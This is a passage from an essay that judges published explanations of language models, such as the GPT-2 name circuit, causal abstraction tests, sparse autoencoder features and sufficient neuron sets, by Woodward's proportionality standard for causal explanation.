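Their example is a hypothetical brand of cigarettes that carries a slightly higher risk of lung cancer than the others. A variable that distinguishes this brand represents more of what cancer depends on, so it is more proportional than "smoker or non-smoker". But people who want to avoid lung cancer shouldn't smoke any brand, so they can reasonably ignore the difference between brands.

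Kinney had earlier proposed making this precise by asking how much someone would pay for the finer information before making a decision. In an invented example, the risk is 1 percent for non-smokers, 10 percent for most smokers and 11 percent for smokers of the riskier brand, and a doctor orders a scan whenever the risk is above 5 percent. Learning whether a patient smokes is worth paying for, but learning the brand is worth nothing to the doctor because it can't change the decision. If the threshold were 10.5 percent, the brand would matter.

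Kinney and Lombrozo see four possible responses for Woodward. He could say that people are wrong to discard such information, that they don't really discard it, or that they are trading proportionality for some other virtue, such as simplicity. He could also change the definition of proportionality to allow some loss. Kinney and Lombrozo favor this last response, and point out that several existing methods for simplifying causal models already specify an acceptable loss or use a person's goals to set one.

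### How people choose a level of detail

Woodward treats evidence about what people do as a guide to how we ought to reason, so that evidence is relevant here. When Kinney and Lombrozo wrote their commentary, they knew of no experiment that had directly tested whether people accept lossy compression in general causal claims, but they cite several indirect findings.

- Williams, Lombrozo and Rehder (2013) asked some participants to explain why items belonged to their categories. These participants were more likely than a control group to rely on a single feature that fitted most items, instead of a complicated rule that fitted all of them.
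- Ho and colleagues (2021) had participants find their way to a goal while avoiding obstacles. The participants' mental pictures of the layout left out details that didn't matter for reaching the goal.
- Fernbach, Darlow and Sloman found in 2010 and 2011 that people who estimate how likely an effect is, given one cause, tend to neglect other causes that could also produce it.

The first finding is the closest to lossy compression, because the simple rule got some items wrong. It also shows the danger of such compression, since the study's title calls the result "overgeneralization". The third looks more like an error than a sensible simplification, so such findings don't show that people generally discard the right details.

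We know even less about whether people think in Hitchcock's format, representing the cause separately from how the effect depends on it. Woodward doubts that existing studies, such as one by Lien and Cheng from 2000, address the question. Testing it would also be hard because everyday English barely distinguishes "weighing over 20 pounds made it fall" from a claim that gives the exact weight and a separate rule for when the object falls. Woodward thinks scientists often represent the two separately, and should when they can, but he leaves open whether people do so in everyday reasoning.

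### How much loss to accept

Woodward's first response to Kinney and Lombrozo is that his own examples involve almost no loss. In the gas example, he says, this is a fact of physics that doesn't depend on anyone's goals. He accepts that other cases involve real loss, and says he left them out of his 2021 book partly because he wasn't sure what to say about them.

He then distinguishes two kinds of trade-off. We might give up some detail to serve another goal of causal reasoning. For example, we might prefer "smoking causes lung cancer" to a claim about one brand and one number of cigarettes a day because the general claim applies to more situations. We might also give up detail because information is hard to gather, remember, use or communicate. He doubts that there is a single correct standard for how much proportionality to give up, and he asks what a theory could add if everyone makes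 these trade-offs differently. He would find it extremely interesting if people turned out to make them in much the same way.

Choosing the effect more carefully resolves part of the disagreement. The brand of cigarette matters for explaining a patient's exact risk. But in the invented example, it doesn't affect whether the risk is above 5 percent, so "smoker or non-smoker" loses nothing if that is what we want to explain. Woodward already lets our interests determine which effect we explain, so choosing a coarser effect can achieve much of what Kinney and Lombrozo want from a tolerance for loss, without changing (P*).

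Whether an explanation of a language model is lossy depends on which output variable it is meant to explain. Suppose a simple explanation of pythia-1b predicts the logit difference between "are" and "is" to within 0.5. It is lossy as an explanation of that difference, because the predicted ratio between the two probabilities could be wrong by a factor of up to e^0.5, or about 1.65. But if the actual difference is more than 0.5 from zero on every prompt we want to cover, the explanation always correctly predicts which verb the model ranks higher, so it loses nothing as an explanation of that ranking.

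Choosing a coarser effect doesn't help when the loss affects what we want to explain. If some prompts have a logit difference of only 0.3, the same explanation could predict the wrong verb for them. Under (P*), the missing detail is then an omission, and Woodward doesn't say how much simplicity would make up for it. The researcher has to decide how much error is acceptable for the purpose, preferably before comparing candidates, for the same reason that we should fix the effect in advance. It is also better to report the size of the error with the explanation.

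## Published explanations of language models judged by the requirement

Researchers often report the error of an explanation as a single score, such as the percentage of a logit difference that it reproduces. A score of 87 percent may mean that the explanation omits something, that it is wrong about something, or that errors in both directions partly cancel. To judge an explanation by (P*), we therefore have to look at what the researchers changed and what they measured. Interpretability researchers have their own standards and don't claim to meet Woodward's requirement, although some of them identify the same faults in their own terms.

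### A circuit for choosing between two names

GPT-2 small usually completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) set out to explain this in *Interpretability in the Wild*. The effect they chose to explain was the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the other name. Across 100,000 sentences, this difference averaged 3.56, and the correct name scored higher in 99.3 percent of them.

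The cause variables are the outputs of 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, each at a particular position in the sentence. Some heads detect that "John" has already appeared. Others use this information to reduce the attention that a group of name-copying heads gives to "John", so that they copy "Mary" to the output. The circuit also includes two heads that make the correct name less likely and eight backup heads that take over when the main copying heads fail.

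The test replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with its average over sentences that had the same structure but three different names. These averages still indicate that a name should come next, but not which name occurs twice. The average logit difference fell from 3.56 to 3.10, so the circuit preserved 87 percent of it.

The missing 0.46 is an omission, and a further test revealed larger ones. Suppose a model has two identical routes to an answer, each sufficient on its own. An explanation that cites only one route would score 100 percent, but it would wrongly predict that the model fails when that route is disabled. Wang and colleagues therefore disabled the same heads in the circuit and in the whole model and compared the results. The results were close when they disabled random heads or a whole group with the same role. When they searched for the worst cases, the circuit's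 logit difference departed from the model's by up to 3.09, which is almost the size of the original effect. The circuit therefore omits dependences that appear only when some of its own heads are disabled.

An average can also make a worse explanation look better. Wang and colleagues compared their circuit with a simpler one that left out the backup heads and the heads that reduce the model's preference for the correct name. The simpler circuit's average logit difference was within about 0.1 of the whole model's, closer than that of their own circuit, yet it did much worse on the disabling test. Leaving out heads that lower the logit difference probably offset the effect of other omissions.

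The circuit does better at predicting how the model responds to new prompts. If the model relies on detecting the repeated name, repeating both names should cause more errors. Wang and colleagues tried passages that introduce John and Mary, mention Mary again in an extra sentence, and then have John give something away. The model preferred "John" 23 percent of the time, compared with 0.4 percent when the extra sentence mentioned John instead. By (P*), an explanation is better if it shows what would happen under such changes. The researchers add that someone could have thought of these passages without the circuit, and that they don't fully understand how the model processes them.

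The researchers left the MLPs intact throughout, but disabling all the MLPs after the first layer makes the model unable to do the task. The explanation therefore holds only when the MLPs work normally. It is also somewhat redundant, because each head outputs 64 numbers while the account of what the heads do involves only names and positions. Under Woodward's current definition, this redundancy is not a fault.

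### How later tests changed the picture

The figure of 87 percent depends heavily on how it is calculated. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model's logit difference is 6 on one sentence and 1 on another, while a circuit's is 4 on the first and 2 on the second. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 3/3.5, or 86 percent. Averaging the percentages for the two sentences, 67 and 200, gives 133 percent. Neither figure shows that the circuit is wrong about both sentences. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* reports the same pattern for the real circuit. The second method gives a much higher score than the first, and scores for individual sentences vary so widely that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many single examples.

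Wang and colleagues also specified which heads influence which others. Their test kept all the connections among the 26 heads, so it didn't check this part of the explanation. When the later study kept only the specified connections, the median score rose well above 100 percent. Bayat Makou and colleagues compared the two kinds of test on their own copying circuits. Keeping every outgoing connection of the selected components, instead of only the selected connections, raised the apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points, but the higher figure measures a larger explanation than the one the researchers had stated.

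The choice of replacement values matters too. The 2024 study includes a tiny transformer that researchers built by hand to calculate what fraction of the letters so far are x's. One of its connections carries only the positions of the letters, which are the same for every input. Setting this connection's value to zero breaks the calculation, so by (M*) the connection is a cause of the output. Swapping in the value from another input doesn't reveal this, because the new value is the same as the old one, just as when h₁ is patched in the small model and is 1 in both runs.

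Values that are too unusual cause a different problem. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) describes a test that keeps a set of named heads and replaces the outputs of about a thousand others. When the replacement values were far from the heads' normal outputs, the later layers received activations unlike any they normally process, and the test no longer distinguished better sets of heads from worse ones. Using averages over matched prompts as the replacement values solved this. The test covers only how the heads read stored information at the end of the prompt, so showing how the model stored it required separate experiments.

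Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, tested the name circuit on the model's mistakes. GPT-2 small preferred the wrong name in 884 of their 100,000 test sentences, and an explanation of which name the model prefers should cover these sentences too. The researchers tested the original circuit and three found by automated methods, again replacing everything outside the circuit with averages. In the table, an average score of 100 percent means that the circuit's average logit difference equals the model's.

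| Circuit | Size | Average score | Model's correct choices reproduced | Model's errors reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 26 heads | 96% | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| ACDC | 402 connections | 117% | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| EAP-IG | 6,498 connections | 99% | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| Edge Pruning | About 260 connections | 149% | 98.3% | 11.4% |

The original circuit chose the right name on about 85 percent of the sentences where the model chose the wrong one. It is false as an account of those choices because it omits some of the heads involved. The researchers searched for the missing heads and added 63, counting a head once for each position in the sentence. On 26,000 new sentences, the share of the model's errors that the circuit reproduced rose from 14.2 to 75.1 percent, while agreement on correct choices fell only from 99.3 to 98.9 percent. Random additions of the same kind reproduced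 at most 41 percent of the errors, and biasing the original circuit toward the repeated name reproduced 20 percent.

One of the missing causes is the object that John gives. According to the original account, the model finds the repeated name and copies the other one, so it shouldn't matter whether John gives a bone or a snack. In the 137 errors that the larger circuit newly reproduced, Zhang and colleagues replaced what the added heads had read from the object with the corresponding information for "snack". This restored the correct name in 107 cases. In 68 of these, the correction disappeared when they also held fixed the heads that steer the copying away from the repeated name. The object therefore affects the answer partly through heads that were already in the circuit. Describing those heads more finely wouldn't fix the omission, because the account leaves out one of their inputs.

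A circuit can fail to reproduce a model's errors even when it isn't missing a mechanism. Models tend to make mistakes when two answers have almost equal logits, so a small inaccuracy in the circuit is enough to change its answer. When Zhang and colleagues compared correct and incorrect answers with similar margins, several of the gaps shrank on multiple-choice science questions, but all the gaps on the name task remained. They regard reproducing errors as necessary for a good explanation but not sufficient.

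### High-level variables matched to activations

A circuit is made of parts of the network. We can also use causal abstraction, where we start from an algorithm that people understand and look for activations that play the role of its variables. This requires a rule that translates states of the network into states of the algorithm, and matching interventions on the two must have matching results.

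*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) uses a network that adds three numbers to explain how to test such a match. Suppose the hypothesis is that the network first computes the sum of the first two numbers at a certain location. We run it on (1, 2, 3), but replace the activation at that location with its value from a run on (4, 5, 6). If the hypothesis is right, the network should output 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. The paper calls this an interchange intervention. It is a form of activation patching in which we use the algorithm to predict the result of each swap, so a wrong prediction shows that a hypothesized dependence is false.

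They applied the method to BERT, an early transformer, which they trained to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The effect variable is this three-way answer. The candidate causes are logical relations between matching phrases in the two sentences, such as the relation between their objects. They took 1,000 sentence pairs that the network classified correctly and swapped activations between every two of them, which made a million swaps for each location they tested.

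The algorithm didn't predict every result, so the paper looked for the largest group of examples within which it did. For almost every relation, this group was a significant share of the 1,000 examples at some location in BERT. The groups were much smaller in an older kind of network, which was also much worse at the task. Probes had detected the relation between the objects at nearly every location, but the swaps worked at only a few.

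Restricting a claim to the examples where it holds makes it true by removing the false dependence, but the claim then omits the other examples. It is also hard to use. The search selects examples by the results of the swaps, so unless the selected sentences have something else in common, we have to run the experiment on a new sentence to find out whether the claim covers it.

Later studies often report the percentage of swaps whose results the algorithm predicts. This percentage can make an explanation look more complete than it is. Suppose there are two possible answers, and that the proposed variable controls the answer in a fraction g of the swaps. In the rest, the network gives the predicted answer half the time by luck. The accuracy is then

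g + (1 − g)/2,

so an accuracy of 90 percent means that g is only 80 percent. Even at 100 percent, the test usually counts only which answer ranks first. A variable could pass and still leave out most of what determines the size of the logit difference.

The percentage also doesn't show whether the failures are scattered or concentrated. If all of them involve one kind of sentence, we can make the explanation accurate by adding a condition. If they have no pattern, the variable is probably at the wrong grain, or something else in the network affects the answer.

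### Variables contrived to fit

In the addition example, the hypothesis concerns a fixed location in the network. Researchers now usually allow the high-level variable to be a direction, or several directions, spread across many neurons. The definition of causal abstraction would allow it to be any function of the activation. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that without some restriction, such as the one to directions, almost any algorithm matches almost any network that performs the same task. The proof's main assumptions are that different inputs always produce different activations, and that at every layer some activation leads to each possible output.

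The small model, where the logit difference is D = h₁ + 2h₂, illustrates this. Suppose the two tokens are names and the model should choose the name that the sentence doesn't repeat. There are four kinds of sentence, with invented activations.

| First name | Which name the sentence repeats | Activation | D | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The first | (1, −1, 0) | −1 | B |
| A | The second | (1, 1, 0) | 3 | A |
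| B | The first | (3, 0, 0) | 3 | A |
| B | The second | (0, −1, 0) | −2 | B |

Suppose someone claims that the model stores whether the sentence repeats the first name or the second. No coordinate of the activation records this, but we can build a variable that does by using the table to look up which sentence produced each activation. To change the variable from "the second" to "the first" in a sentence that begins with A, we replace (1, 1, 0) with (1, −1, 0). D falls from 3 to −1, as it should if the claim is true. All such swaps succeed, but they would also succeed for which name comes first, or for any other property that distinguishes the sentences, because the table lets us find the complete activation of the sentence that would have the value we want.

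Woodward's requirement may not always rule out such variables. The contrived variable is a cause by (M*), since changing it while keeping the first name fixed changes D. The table gives the right D for all four sentences, so it contains no false dependence, but it covers only four activations. The weighted sum s = h₁ + 2h₂, together with the formula D = s, covers every activation, so it is the better explanation by (P*). But (P*) only compares explanations that somebody has produced. In the middle of a real network, where nobody has a formula like this, a contrived variable might have no better alternative.

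Sutter and colleagues showed that such variables also occur in practice. They tested an algorithm much like the one in the table on Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters, training a nonlinear function to match activations to the algorithm's variable. With the largest model, an eight-layer function predicted the result of nearly every swap at every stage of training they examined. It did so even when the model's weights were still random, although the model only began to do the task after about 3,000 training steps.

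The function's accuracy was low on test sentences with names that weren't in its training data. If the explanation is meant to cover all names, it states a false dependence, and we can reject it. If it is meant to cover only the names used in training, it may be true, but it omits the others. Testing on new inputs therefore excludes many contrived variables.

If a contrived function predicted the result of every swap for every input, (P*) would give us no reason to call an explanation based on it false or incomplete. Woodward's tentative demand for coherence could still count against the explanation, and so could his requirement that an explanation display what the effect depends on. The contrived function is a network with several layers, so knowing that the output depends on its value doesn't tell us which activations have that value. We would have to run the function on each activation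 to find out, much as we would run the original model.

A simpler remedy is to allow only linear functions. In the same experiments, linear functions came close to perfect accuracy only in the fully trained model, which suggests that they reflect something the model had learned. Sutter and colleagues find this intuitively persuasive but see no principled argument for it. The restriction could also exclude a correct explanation, such as the rule D = ab, which no single direction can represent.

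Untrained networks provide a useful check on any method. An algorithm that always outputs the correct name doesn't describe a model with random weights, which doesn't reliably choose the correct name when we don't intervene on it. The usual score doesn't reflect this because it counts only the results of swaps. We should first check that the algorithm predicts the model's ordinary outputs, and then repeat the search on a copy of the network with random weights. If the search is just as successful there, the trained model's score isn't evidence that it uses the algorithm.

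### Features and the unexplained remainder

Instead of starting from an algorithm, researchers can use learned features as the variables. The second network that finds them, usually a sparse autoencoder, has a dictionary of directions and rewrites an activation r as

r = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + e,

where each d is a direction from the dictionary, each f is a number that measures how strongly that feature is active, and e is whatever the features fail to reproduce. The f's are the cause variables, and the effect is usually a logit difference.

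An explanation that includes only the features omits any dependence on e. Suppose the small model is at (1, 1, 0), where D is 3, and the features add up to (0.9, 0.8, 0.5). The remainder is (0.1, 0.2, −0.5), and D calculated from the features alone is 2.5. The size of the remainder, which researchers often use to judge a dictionary, is a poor guide to how much the explanation omits. A remainder of the same length could leave D unchanged if it lay entirely in h₃, or change D by about 1.2 if it lay in the direction that affects D most.

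Explanations that use only some of the features can miss far more. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) used circuits of such features to study sentences that are briefly ambiguous as one reads them. A score of 1 meant that a circuit reproduced the model's logit difference. Two circuits from a Gemma model scored 0.07 and 0.23, while another circuit scored 3.48. The low scores are evidence of large omissions. The circuit that scored 3.48 had a logit difference about three and a half times the model's, so the features missing from it must on balance reduce the difference. Adding more features moved the score slowly and unevenly toward 1.

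The dictionary's size also affects the grain of the variables. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, present evidence that sparse autoencoders do not find the unique and complete list of basic features that many researchers hoped for. They trained a further autoencoder on the directions in a large dictionary and found that many of these directions were combinations of features from a smaller dictionary, and so not basic. They also transferred features between dictionaries of different sizes, which showed that the lists are incomplete.

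Suppose that a small dictionary has one feature for plural nouns, while a large one has separate features for plural tools and plural animals. If we explain why a model prefers "are" after "The keys to the cabinet" by citing the feature for plural tools, we make the same mistake as we would by saying that Sophie pecked because the target was scarlet. The explanation may be true, but we can't infer from it what the model would do if the subject were "dogs". We could instead cite the general plural feature, or list all the specific ones and state how the logit difference depends on them. Either explanation satisfies (P*), as long as the kind of noun makes no further difference once we have fixed the plural feature.

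Leask and colleagues suggest that researchers who keep using these dictionaries should choose a size that suits the task. Woodward's account supports this advice. The distinctions that matter depend on the effect being explained, so we shouldn't expect one dictionary to have the right level of detail for every task. For example, the kind of noun may be irrelevant to the choice between "are" and "is", but it could matter a great deal to the choice between "rusty" and "hungry".

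Features can also suggest dependences that play no part in the model's normal behavior. Models represent more features than they have dimensions, so the directions that represent them overlap. For example, if three directions in a plane are 120 degrees apart, any two of them have an overlap of −0.5. If the first feature has strength 2, anything that reads along the second direction receives −1, even if the two features are unrelated. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) study the resulting connections in a one-layer transformer and point out that a large weight can join two features that never interact on real text.

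Anthropic researchers studying Claude 3.5 Haiku found many connections between features that were never active together across millions of tokens. Such a connection would have a real effect if we forced both features to be active. But we infer a false dependence if we read the weights as a description of how the model processes ordinary text.

Attribution graphs avoid most of these unused connections by including only features that are active on one prompt. Each graph shows how much those features contribute to one another and to the output. A graph for "The keys to the cabinet" can show which features raised the logit of "are", but it too is incomplete, because it leaves out features that would have become active if the subject had been singular. To learn how the logit difference depends on the subject, we need graphs for other prompts, and interventions to check whether the features have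 the effects the graphs show.

Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from trying to describe all of a model's mechanisms. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team now favors work likely to help with safety immediately or within about 18 months, partly because of a growing need to investigate misbehavior and to monitor reasoning that models don't put into words. Google DeepMind's team announced a similar shift away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

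An explanation of a single logit difference could do very well by Woodward's standard even if most of the network remained unexplained, because (P*) concerns only the chosen effect. But the name circuit is a reason for caution, because even a detail as incidental as the object of a sentence affected which name the model chose.

### Small sets of neurons that guarantee an output

Some researchers think it was a mistake to replace neurons with learned features. In the informal essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues, as a working hypothesis, that a network's own neurons are its natural building blocks. Early work on an image model had found neurons that seemed to combine unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata blames this mostly on flaws in that model's design, and reports that with ordinary improvements to the architecture, 99 to 100 percent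 of the neurons in the last layer are easy to interpret.

If this also holds for language models, neurons would be easier to name and describe, but that wouldn't by itself show that they are the right variables for explaining a particular output. A neuron that clearly responds to plural nouns might have no effect on the verb, or it might be one of many neurons that affect it.

A common way to connect neurons to an output is to look for a small set that is sufficient for it, meaning that as long as these neurons keep their values, the model gives this output whatever values the other neurons take. The cause variables in such an explanation are the neurons in the set, and the effect is whether the output occurs.

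In the small model, suppose that h₁ and h₂ each lie between −1 and 1. If h₂ is 1, D is at least 1, so token A ranks above token B for every value of h₁. The single number h₂ is therefore a sufficient set, and the claim that A ranks higher because h₂ is 1 contains no false dependence. But it leaves out what would happen if h₂ were lower. At h₂ = 0.6, A still ranks higher for every value of h₁. At h₂ = 0, the ranking depends entirely on h₁, which the explanation omits. At h₂ = −1, B always ranks higher.

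If we know that a set of neurons is sufficient for an output, we know when the output occurs but not when it would fail to occur. By Woodward's standard, the explanation is true but omits most of the pattern, as the scarlet explanation of Sophie's pecking does. In the small model, the whole pattern is that A ranks higher when h₁ + 2h₂ is above zero. Making the set as small as possible removes unnecessary neurons but doesn't add the missing information.

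Sufficient sets are also easy to find. Fixing every number in a model's final activation fixes its output. We can then release the numbers one by one, keeping fixed only those whose release could change which token ranks first. This procedure always ends with a set that guarantees the output and has no unnecessary members, even if the network's weights are random, so the existence of such a set is not evidence of anything the model learned. A set would be more informative if it were much smaller than those found in an untrained copy, or if the same neurons were sufficient on many prompts.

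The result of the test also depends on what the rest of the network is doing. Suppose a researcher holds h₂ at its average value, say 0, and finds that h₁ = 1 is enough for A to rank higher. When the model runs normally, h₂ might be −1, and then B ranks higher even though h₁ = 1. The name circuit fails in a similar way. With everything else held at its average, the circuit's heads produced the correct name on most of the sentences that the full model got wrong. In the full model, heads outside the circuit made the other name rank higher.

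To find out when an output would fail, we have to change the neurons in the set. Yao and colleagues did this in pythia-1b by swapping the values of 18 neurons and a head, which reversed the model's average verb preference. Arora and colleagues' set of about 200 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B reproduces nearly all of the logit difference on several agreement tasks, but we can't tell from that result alone which changes to those neurons would make the model choose the wrong verb. We could find out by gradually moving the neurons toward their values for a subject of the other number and recording where the preference reverses. In the small model at (1, 1, 0), for example, B overtakes A once h₂ falls below −0.5.
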